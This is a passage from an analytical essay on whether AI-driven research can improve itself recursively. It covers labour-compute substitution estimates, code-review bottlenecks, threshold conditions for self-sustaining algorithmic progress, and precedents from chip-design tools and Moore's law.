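This first version gave a σ of 2.58, well inside the range for substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They defined this number as the company's research compute divided by the compute used to train its models, multiplied by a constant for how well smaller experiments predict larger ones. This added training compute as a variable in the calculation. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements, like buses and drivers.

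The results differ because the second input became cheaper relative to wages in one case and more expensive in the other, while companies spent a growing share of their money on it in both. Compute became much cheaper, and buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are using it to replace other things. A single near-frontier experiment became more expensive because models grew so fast, and spending a larger share on something as its price rises suggests that other things can't replace it.

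The two versions have different implications for an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion plausible if labour and compute are substitutes. If labour and compute are complements, it could happen only if research got easier so quickly that human researchers would produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible. Davidson's argument that better algorithms make room for more experiments also fails in the second version, because they stretch research compute and training compute equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

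Each version has a serious weakness. If the first were right, adding training compute should hardly have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The second rests on much poorer data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. For the same company and year, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would matter little, but a gap this large suggests that the two sources don't count the same things as research.

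The remaining data have problems too. The staff numbers include salespeople and managers as well as researchers, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu found the same split between substitutes and complements in every variation they tried, so probably no single one of these choices explains the disagreement.

Controlled experiments would be more informative. A laboratory could give similar teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much each team improves its algorithms. If teams with a tenth of the compute did nearly as well, labour would be a good substitute for compute. The laboratory could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. It could also retrain models with old and new algorithms on the same data, because some apparent progress in algorithms may come from better data. AI researchers might not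 be able to produce better data by thinking alone.

The most useful of these experiments need as much compute as a leading company's largest training run, which very few organisations can afford. A short trial could also mislead, because teams that suddenly lost most of their compute would have had no time to learn to work without it.

### Where the queue moves in software work

Software companies have already made writing code much faster, and they keep detailed records of the steps that follow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it is merged into the main code.

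The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues reached a more cautious estimate, a factor of 1.46, by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI and allowing for company-wide changes in each month.

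Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

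These numbers and the waiting times both fit the idea that the queue moved from writing to review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among those that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge and at least 114 hours at the peak.

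But the study can't establish how much the review step held the company back. Nobody experimentally varied the number of reviewers, and AI-written changes may have been harder to review in ways the records don't capture. Output also doubled despite the shortage of reviewers, because the company sent less of its code through them, a kind of reorganisation that Amdahl's law doesn't account for.

It is less clear whether the automated reviews were an adequate replacement. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. However, He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later.

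The fall in human review may have more to do with the volume of code than with whether AI wrote it. At this company, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports something similar across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it.

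A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. It measured coding activity in commits, the small bundles of changes programmers save as they work. The full set of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits by about 180%, but the number of releases, the numbered versions users can install, rose by only 30%.

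The 30% figure excludes autonomous agents because they cannot publish releases. Without them, commits still rose by about 140%, far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a chain of production stages, in which each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort. They fitted the chain to autocomplete, which speeds up only the writing of code, and found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between the two inputs. At that value, more code is little use without more human effort at the next stage. If a tool makes one stage infinitely productive and nothing else changes, the next stage's output grows by

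(1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1)) = 0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59 times

where θ, estimated at 0.75, measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the stage before. Unlimited code would therefore raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

This is good evidence that later stages absorb most of the gain, but it doesn't show that review is the stage responsible. Testing, design decisions and choosing when to publish also come between a commit and a release, and developers may put more changes into each version. The 0.25 also doesn't carry over to AI research, because it describes human effort in software projects, not experimental compute.

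This limit may not last even in software. When Demirer and colleagues applied the formula to agents that work alongside a programmer, using the autocomplete figures, it predicted far smaller gains in commits and pull requests than they observed. This is probably because the agents also help with the later stages, which makes some of the human effort that the formula holds fixed more productive.

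## The condition under which improvement sustains itself

Even if AI helps with every stage of the work, the gains may not sustain themselves. Whether they do depends on the strength of the whole loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models and those models help produce better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining improvement that researchers could, in principle, measure.

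### From algorithms to capability and back

They begin with a model of research that Chad Jones published in 1995. In their version, the central quantity, A, is algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles if a laboratory finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, better algorithms raised A about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

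How fast researchers improve A depends on their number and on A itself. A higher A can help, because past discoveries serve as tools for new ones, or it can hurt, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Suppose when A is 1% higher, the same staff add to it 0.4% faster. The elasticity is then 0.4, and percentage growth slows because the additions grow more slowly than A does. With a fixed staff, growth can speed up only if the elasticity exceeds 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, so firms have needed more and more researchers to keep growth steady. Historical estimates for AI algorithms are also below 1 when they exclude AI's help with the research.

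AI opens a second route. Better algorithms turn the same training compute into a more capable model, which then speeds up the search for better algorithms. The strength of this route is the product of its two elasticities. If 1% more efficiency gives 0.5% more capability, and 1% more capability makes discovery 1% faster, the second route contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Adding the direct effect gives

0.4 + (0.5 × 1) = 0.9

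so this laboratory still slows down. If 1% more capability made discovery 1.4% faster, the total would be 0.4 + (0.5 × 1.4) = 1.1, and progress would accelerate with no extra staff or chips. In general, acceleration sustains itself when

direct effect of A + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

The left-hand side is the total elasticity. The table shows how long successive doublings of A take at different values of this elasticity, if the first takes 12 months and the elasticity stays constant.

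| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 48 months | 23 years |
| 0.9 | 12.9 months | 15.8 months | 22 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.1 | 11.2 months | 9.1 months | 6.4 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days |

These are the same three regimes as in the testing-tools example. Early measurements again barely distinguish them, because laboratories at 0.9 and 1.1 differ by less than two months on the second doubling.

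The validation bottleneck mainly affects the last link, from capability to discovery. If AI labour and experiments are complements, this link weakens as AI labour becomes plentiful, so a laboratory that starts above 1 can later fall below 1.

### What survives testing

Burtsev arrives at a closely related threshold, but gives the losses between an idea and a working successor a term of their own:

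R = surviving fraction × gain ÷ hardening

He calls R the recursive reproduction number. The gain measures how much better AI would speed up research if nothing went to waste. He calls the surviving fraction "operational closure". Hardening measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below.

Suppose the gain is 3 and the hardening is 2. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, on which a step of 0.1 makes a fixed set of research tasks about 10% cheaper. With a gain of 3, this step would make research 35% more productive if the whole benefit survived. If only half survives, research becomes 16% more productive, but the problems have become harder too, which costs 18%. Research ends up about 5% slower than before the step. If a fraction of 0.8 survives, it ends up about 4% faster. The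 corresponding reproduction numbers are

0.5 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.75

0.8 × 3 ÷ 2 = 1.2

The same AI, facing equally hard problems, can therefore fall above or below the threshold depending on how much of its work survives. The break-even fraction is two thirds.

The formula also shows why more ideas may not raise R. If a new model produces twice as many good ideas, the gain might double from 3 to 6. But if the laboratory can only test and adopt as many as before, the surviving fraction halves and R stays the same. Extra staff and chips make progress faster, but in the simplest version of the model they don't change R unless they also have some other effect, such as letting a larger share of improvements through.

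Burtsev makes optimistic assumptions about this fraction in his simulations. In one scenario, the gain is 3 and the surviving fraction starts at 0.5, then rises towards 1 as AI becomes more capable. R climbs from 0.75 to a peak of about 1.06, then falls back below 1 as the remaining problems get harder. The short period above 1 helps bring forward artificial general intelligence, which he places halfway to the limit of current methods, from 24 years to 13. But he chose the gain, the rate at which problems get harder and the path of the surviving fraction for illustration, because nobody has measured them. The rising fraction also assumes that validation improves along with AI, which someone who believes in the validation bottleneck would dispute. If the fraction stayed at 0.5, R would only fall from its starting value of 0.75.

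Laboratories can also cross the threshold together. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.75 from their own work, and each adds 0.3 to the other's through published methods and shared software. Their combined R is then 1.05. An estimate based on only one laboratory could therefore miss a feedback loop that involves several.

### The speed limit set by the development cycle

An R above 1 means that gains grow, but it doesn't mean that they grow quickly. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The lead can't speed up research until the laboratory has built the discovery into a successor, tested it and put it to work. However quickly the researchers work in the meantime, the lead can grow at most R-fold per cycle. Burtsev expresses this limit as

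maximum growth rate = ln R ÷ length of the cycle

With an R of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the lead's maximum continuous growth rate is ln(1.2) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.36 a year. Over two cycles, the lead grows by a factor of at most 1.2 × 1.2, or 44% a year, so it takes at least about 1.9 years to double. This growth is in addition to any progress the laboratory would have made anyway.

A better testing tool could raise the limit in two ways. If it let every real improvement through, R would rise to 1.5 and the lead could grow 2.25-fold a year. If it left R at 1.2 but cut the cycle to three months, the lead could roughly double each year. A tool that did both would allow fivefold growth a year. But a tool that cut the cycle to three months might also lower the surviving fraction to 0.6. R would then be 0.9, and the lead would shrink however short the cycle became.

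Eth and Davidson think the cycle does not have to stay long. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a laboratory could use part of the gain to cut training time to a third and the rest to make the model effectively ten times larger. They think training time is more likely to delay an explosion than prevent one, but acknowledge the question is open.

### Why a real acceleration can stop

A loop can pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. One cause is that AI improves some parts of a system much more than others. Suppose that training a model takes two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only the second. Each time AI halves the compute the second process needs, the total falls, from 100 units to 75, then to 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1. The first halving makes training 33% more efficient, the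 second 20%, the third 11% and the fourth 6%. Even if the second process came to need no compute, training would be only twice as efficient as it was at the start.

During this spurt, AI may be improving the second process faster and faster. But that process's share of the total cost falls from 50% to 33%, 20% and then 11%, so each further improvement does less for the next model and the loop weakens. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the parts of a product instead of the steps in a research project.

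A low limit on further improvement can have the same effect. Kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, can become at most twice as fast if they already run at 50% of the maximum possible speed. Other methods have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is easy, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where checking is expensive, such as designing a new architecture. If they are right, spurts of improvement would tend to end with the remaining costs concentrated in the parts that are hardest to test. Improvement could speed up again if AI learned to improve those parts too, or if a new method opened up another set of easy gains. A few years of acceleration followed by a slowdown would fit this picture well.

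### How strong is the loop today?

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of A on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. The return is 1 under the assumption that both A and research effort triple every year.

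They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across past models, each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, which makes the third factor about 6.5 in the units of the formula. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last.

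They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The loop therefore has a strength of about 0.56, and would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself.

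The 9% is uncertain because it depends on the engineers' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research effort rises less than engineers' productivity because research needs compute too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third and compute stays fixed, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or 1.59. That reduces the 9% to about 3% per point, so the loop would have to be about five times stronger to sustain itself.

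However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. Each of the last four points would then have raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold, although the same adjustment for labour would cut this to about 6%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

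The 15% threshold is no more certain. The next table shows the threshold under other listed estimates of algorithmic progress, assuming research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly growth in A | Return to research | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, for initial training at small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold, for initial training at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18% |
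| 3-fold, the figure they use | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold, for the whole development process | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% would already be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know how much of total spending it represents. Including it would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

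If algorithms improve fastest at large scale, some of their benefit may depend on having more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either A or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 does nothing. They add that a laboratory short of compute could not validate algorithms designed for larger runs. However, researchers may have focused on such algorithms because they expected compute to grow. If compute were fixed, they might look for methods that work better in small runs.

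Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, is more sceptical. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he argued that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, this puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues got 0.56 from a survey, and the adjustment for labour gives about 0.19 from the same survey, so a gap of this size can come entirely from the method of converting engineers' speed into research effort.

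Naam also points out that AI does worse at real research than at benchmarks. OpenAI's records of its internal research tasks suggest that its models succeed without human help 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. On coding tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks that take a person about three hours. This is good evidence that AI can't yet do research alone, but weaker evidence of how strong the loop is, because a model that often needs help can still save its users a lot of time. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

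### If AI did all the research

Eth and Davidson's estimate applies to a later stage, when AI can do every task in AI research and the hardware supply is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, so progress accelerates.

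The threshold between these cases is r = 1, where r is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson's main evidence comes from image recognition, where Epoch AI compared growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical constraints.

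Eth and Davidson then adjust these numbers by judgement. They raise r to a best guess of 1 to 4 because the data leave out improvements made after initial training and abilities that earlier models lacked altogether. They then lower it to 0.5 to 2 because researchers had more compute every year in the past, but would not in their scenario. The final range spans the threshold, and each adjustment is large enough to change whether r exceeds it. Chan and colleagues cite later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those values and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

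These figures conflict less with Cunningham and colleagues' calibration than they seem to. Eth and Davidson's r is essentially the return to research in the three-factor formula, and Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 falls inside their range. The two analyses differ mainly in the other two factors. Today, a doubling of efficiency produces a model that raises research effort by perhaps 48%, or much less after the adjustment for labour. Eth and Davidson assume that under full automation the same doubling doubles the research workforce. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now but strong enough later. Chan and colleagues expect roughly this, as they think productivity gains are still below the threshold but probably approaching it.

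Naam also disagrees about the later stage. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough, because returns would still diminish. Limited compute for experiments is another reason to doubt a runaway. Eth and Davidson lower their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to account for this limit, but they don't base the reduction on direct measurement.

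Progress could still be very fast below the threshold. In Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 0.7, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last. Despite this slowdown, software capability grows about 30-fold in the first ten months.

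## Whether tool-building compounds

Estimates of the feedback loop in AI research rely on a few years of poor data. Computing has a longer record, because engineers have used computers to build better computers for more than half a century. If small gains from tools accumulate into large ones, that record should show it.

### Engelbart and the UberTool

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, planned for this kind of accumulation in 1962. His paper *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed using computers to make people better at solving difficult problems of every kind. He meant a way of working that combined human hunches with better concepts, notation and machines, rather than "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations" (quoted in Nielsen, 2015).

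Engelbart's method, which he called bootstrapping, aimed to improve the ability to improve. His team would build tools, use them for its own work, and so get faster at building the next set. In 1968 the team showed about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and teleconferencing.

Forty years later, the economist Robin Hanson compared Engelbart's team to UberTool, an imaginary company whose staff would improve a set of tools, use the better versions to improve them again, and advance so fast that they could take over the world. Engelbart never promised anything like this, but Hanson thought he had come closest to attempting it. Engelbart saw early which tools would matter, and he had a skilled team to build them. Hanson asked what odds of success an observer should have given that team. The team didn't get far ahead of everyone else,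 which is a reason to give the next UberTool low odds too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied on 26 November 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) later published the exchange as a book. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Engelbart*, a short summary on the forum LessWrong, he argued that the mouse made people more productive but not much better at producing further gains. He compared the mouse to an optimising compiler, which translates source code into fast machine code. Compiling its own source code may make the compiler 50% faster, but the faster version makes the same optimisations, so repeating the process gains nothing.

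Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking a computer could help with. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but struggling with the typewriter took only a tenth as much of their effort as he believed. The real gain would be 2%, because writers would still have to think of the sentences and arguments themselves. Inventing better tools also involves thinking that the tools don't speed up. If a 50% gain in a team's productivity leads to a further 10% and then 1%, the team ends up about 67% more productive and stops improving.

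Small size was another obstacle. If a team produces 1% of the technology it relies on, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up that technology's overall development by only 0.5%.

Yudkowsky expected a different outcome if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the engineers' thinking. Improving such a tool would make it better at the work of improving it further, including the creative part that the mouse didn't affect. Engelbart's experience can't show whether he was right, because Engelbart's tools never did that part. Current AI research agents do some of it, which makes them a better test than the mouse, but people still decide which results to trust.

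In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *Recursion, Magic*, Hanson reasonably questioned whether modern computer tools made office workers only 10% more productive than the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Engelbart's team did not get far ahead of the rest of the world, but the rest of the world adopted many of its ideas. Compounding could be real but invisible inside one team because competitors buy or copy the tools, so it is better to look for it across a whole industry.

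### Chips designed on earlier chips

Nobody could draw a modern chip by hand, so engineers describe what the circuit should do in a specialised programming language, and software translates the description into logic gates. Other programs position the gates and connect them with wires. Simulators run the design on test inputs before a factory makes anything. All this software runs on earlier chips, so each generation of chips helps design the next.

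The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast produced jointly by the chip industry, tried to estimate how much money design tools had saved. ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001) put the cost of designing a chip for a handheld organiser at about $15 million, and calculated that it would have been $342 million, or 23 times as much, without the advances in design technology since 1993. ITRS's *Design* (2011) put the cost of designing the hardware of a chip for portable consumer devices at $25.7 million. Without the advances made between 1993 and 2009, it would have been about $7.7 billion, or 300 times as much.

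Taken literally, these figures mean that design tools improved 23-fold in the first eight years and another 13-fold in the next eight. That would be sustained exponential growth of more than 40% a year, with no sign of acceleration. But the two estimates concern different chips, so the comparison is rough. Critics quoted in Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) also said that the cost estimate used only one company's data on a single design. Without better tools, the industry would have made simpler chips instead of spending $7.7 billion on one for a portable gadget, so the factor of 300 probably overstates what the tools were worth to it.

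Even so, the tools seem to have achieved a fair amount. Although engineers had to check every one of them before trusting it with an expensive chip, the savings continued for at least 16 years.

### The verification that remained

The same 2011 roadmap described verification, the checking of a chip design before manufacture, as "a bottleneck that has now reached crisis proportions". ITRS noted that manufacturing took weeks, while design and verification took months or years and were much harder to schedule.

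Better tools have not made verification a smaller part of the work in chip design. Verification took an average of 53% of project time in 2018, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*, and that share had barely changed since 2012 even though chips had become larger and more complex. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, the latest edition of the survey behind these figures, still puts it at roughly half. Siemens sells verification software and benefits if the problem looks serious, but the figure has been stable for years.

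The effort spent on verification can grow even when its share of time stays constant. Siemens' *Part 8* (2022), a post on an earlier edition, reports that between 2007 and 2022 the number of verification engineers on a typical project grew by 6.2% a year and the number of designers by 2.7%. Over 15 years, those rates give about 2.5 times as many verification engineers and 1.5 times as many designers. By 2022 projects had about one of each, and the designers spent 49% of their own time on verification. If the verification engineers spent all their time on verification, it took up about three quarters of the two groups' combined time.

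Despite this effort, the first manufactured version of most chips in the survey was not good enough for production, and engineers had to correct the design and make the chip again.

| Survey year | First version worked | How Siemens found participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | Industry mailing lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry mailing lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | Screened participants from an outside supplier |
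| 2026 | 5% | Screened participants from an outside supplier |

The success rate was around 30% for about 20 years before 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 12* (2023), a post on the 2022 edition. Checking therefore improved about as fast as chips grew more complicated, even though the tools used for checking supposedly face the validation bottleneck too.

The recent collapse is harder to interpret. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against treating results from before and after the change in recruitment as exactly equivalent, so part of the fall between 2022 and 2024 may come from asking different people. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same approach, but the 2026 survey had more participants working on processors and AI accelerators, which are probably among the hardest chips to get right. The 5% is also only about 16 of the 320 participants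 who worked on custom chips. Siemens does not claim to know the cause.

One plausible explanation is that the problem has changed. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips in which every block passes its own tests and the software starts correctly on a simulated version, but the product fails when the parts interact under real conditions. Tools that check blocks quickly don't help much with such failures. If this explanation is right, the tools kept up with larger designs for two decades, until designs became complex in a way the tools couldn't handle well.

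The tool loop has also broken once before, at a different point. Simulators used to get faster whenever processors did, without any work by their developers. According to the *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (Foster, 2020), simulation fell behind the growing complexity of designs when processor clock speeds levelled off. Engineers turned to emulators and to prototypes built from reprogrammable chips, both of which imitate a design in hardware and run much faster than simulators. But dividing a very large design among many of these chips can be a major engineering project.

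Siemens (2026) says its prototyping hardware ran trillions of cycles of an NVIDIA design in days, before anyone had manufactured the chip. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. Even if it is accurate, the hardware is still much slower than a finished chip, which at a billion cycles a second would run a trillion cycles in about 17 minutes.

AI is now used in the same work. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI or machine learning beyond trials, mainly to find the causes of faults, write tests and analyse what the tests cover. That figure doesn't measure the use of language models, because the definition of AI included older optimisation methods. Only 9% had integrated AI broadly across verification. The main obstacles were connecting it to existing tools, getting good data, and trusting or explaining its results; cost was not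 among them. The concern about trust fits the argument that a checking tool needs checking, but here it slows adoption without preventing it.

### Why Moore's law needed more researchers

For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. The industry kept adding researchers throughout, so these doublings are a weaker example of compounding tools than they appear to be. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that each doubling now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

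Those researchers also had far better computers than their predecessors, so the eighteenfold increase is the extra effort needed even with better tools. The gains from those tools were large, but the difficulty of the problems grew faster. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would now need about 36 years for a doubling that once took it two years.

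The chip record is strong evidence that an industry can progress exponentially for decades, with tools that clearly help to make better tools, and still stay below the elasticity threshold. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity wherever they looked, in other industries and in individual firms, so chips don't seem to be an exception.

This may not apply to AI, for two reasons. First, Moore's law depends heavily on manufacturing, where researchers have to work with difficult physical materials, and design software is only one part of the loop. A shortage of good ideas in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, is therefore weak evidence about how well programs can improve programs. The second and more important reason, which comes from Yudkowsky, is that faster chips never replaced the engineers, so the size of the research workforce depended on how many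 people companies could train and pay. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, better chips and algorithms would increase the workforce directly. The loop would then supply part of the eighteenfold increase in researchers that the chip industry had to hire. We can't tell from the chip record whether that would be enough.

### Drexler and Lambert on AI research

Eric Drexler, a technology writer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that recursive improvement in AI has already begun, without any single system rewriting itself. Many specialised tools, several of them AI systems, each make some part of research easier, and the research then improves the tools.

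One of Drexler's examples is automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, a program has to calculate how the error would change if each of the network's internal numbers changed slightly. Researchers once derived the formulas for this by hand for every type of model, which was slow and led to mistakes. Software such as Theano automated the derivation, which made new designs much easier to try. Drexler also points to better methods for choosing training settings, which often need a tenth as many trial runs as a simple search through the combinations.

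Drexler accepts that relieving one bottleneck brings only an incremental gain. His case depends on relieving many, particularly those that different research projects share, such as programming, preparing data, tracking experiments and managing computers. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a research cycle has five steps of 20 days each. Halving one step cuts the cycle from 100 days to 90 and makes research 11% faster. Halving the others one at a time brings further increases of 12.5%, 14%, 17% and 20%, so each improvement makes the next one more valuable. With all five halved, research is twice as fast. If the other four steps are halved but validation still takes 20 days, the cycle takes 60 days and research does not get the final 20% increase in speed.

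Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the blog Interconnects, looks at similar tools and sees growing losses, a result he calls "lossy self-improvement". AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. Leading researchers have to make many ideas work together. In his experience, getting the last 1–3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty of refining a model after its initial training, especially when a gain in one area must not damage another.

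Lambert thinks more agents don't solve this, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects models that manage other models to have the same problem. Someone also has to decide which projects get the limited supply of chips, and he thinks internal politics will always slow this down slightly.

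Drexler and Lambert disagree about automated machine learning, or AutoML, which searches for good model designs and settings. Drexler treats it as part of the compounding process. Lambert remembers the excitement about it during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but says it never changed his job. Both can be right, because AutoML can save thousands of trial runs for someone who mainly needs to choose settings but barely help someone whose main problem is deciding what to study.

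Lambert's argument is weaker against AI that can do a researcher's whole job. In an earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress*, he argued that research depends on intuitions about messy data. For example, his team found that a small set of artificial instructions improved a model's mathematics, which he considers a lucky find that no automatic search would have targeted. A reader who expects a software-driven explosion replied that the forecasts Lambert was criticising already allow for this. They predict only about a fivefold acceleration from AI that automates the programming (the reader guessed threefold), and much larger effects later, from AI that also beats people at the messy parts. The dispute is then about whether and when such AI will exist, and the history of tools that assist human researchers is not much help with that.

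As a precedent for today's AI tools, the chip industry fits parts of both accounts. Improvements at many separate steps accumulated for decades, as Drexler would expect. Further progress also kept getting harder, and the industry compensated by adding people, which is closer to Lambert's picture. Neither essay measures how quickly friction grows in AI research, so Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress is a judgement from experience.

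### When one tool pays for the next

A tool compounds if it frees more research effort than it uses up, and if the laboratory can use the surplus to build better tools. The number of times it is reused matters most. Suppose a tool takes 50 days to build and validate and saves half a day per use. After 100 uses it has saved as much time as it took, and after 1,000 it has saved 450 days more than that. Automatic differentiation was so valuable because almost everyone who trained a neural network could use it. A script for one unusual experiment may be just as clever but never save as much time as it took to build and validate.

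The tool must also stay trustworthy without much further testing. If the laboratory has to spend another 50 days validating it for each new generation of models, and uses it only 80 times per generation, it loses 10 days with each one. Chip companies avoid some of this retesting by reusing circuit blocks that have already been verified. Siemens found that the projects with the least verification typically contained many such blocks. But engineers must still test how the blocks behave together, which is where chips increasingly seem to fail.

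Finally, the tool has to relieve the current bottleneck, or the extra work it makes possible will accumulate there. Word processors made typing faster, but the hard part of writing was thinking. In software companies, coding agents have moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it. Because the bottleneck changes as tools succeed, a laboratory can't keep compounding its gains by improving the same tool indefinitely.

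Some tools for AI research meet all these conditions easily. An engineer can check automatic differentiation by changing one number in a network and comparing the actual change in error with the change the tool predicted. This check takes seconds and works for any new design. A tool that predicts the results of large experiments would relieve a much tighter bottleneck, and a laboratory could use it on every idea. But it might need another costly round of validation for each new generation of models.

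## Whether simulation and small-scale tests can make validation cheap

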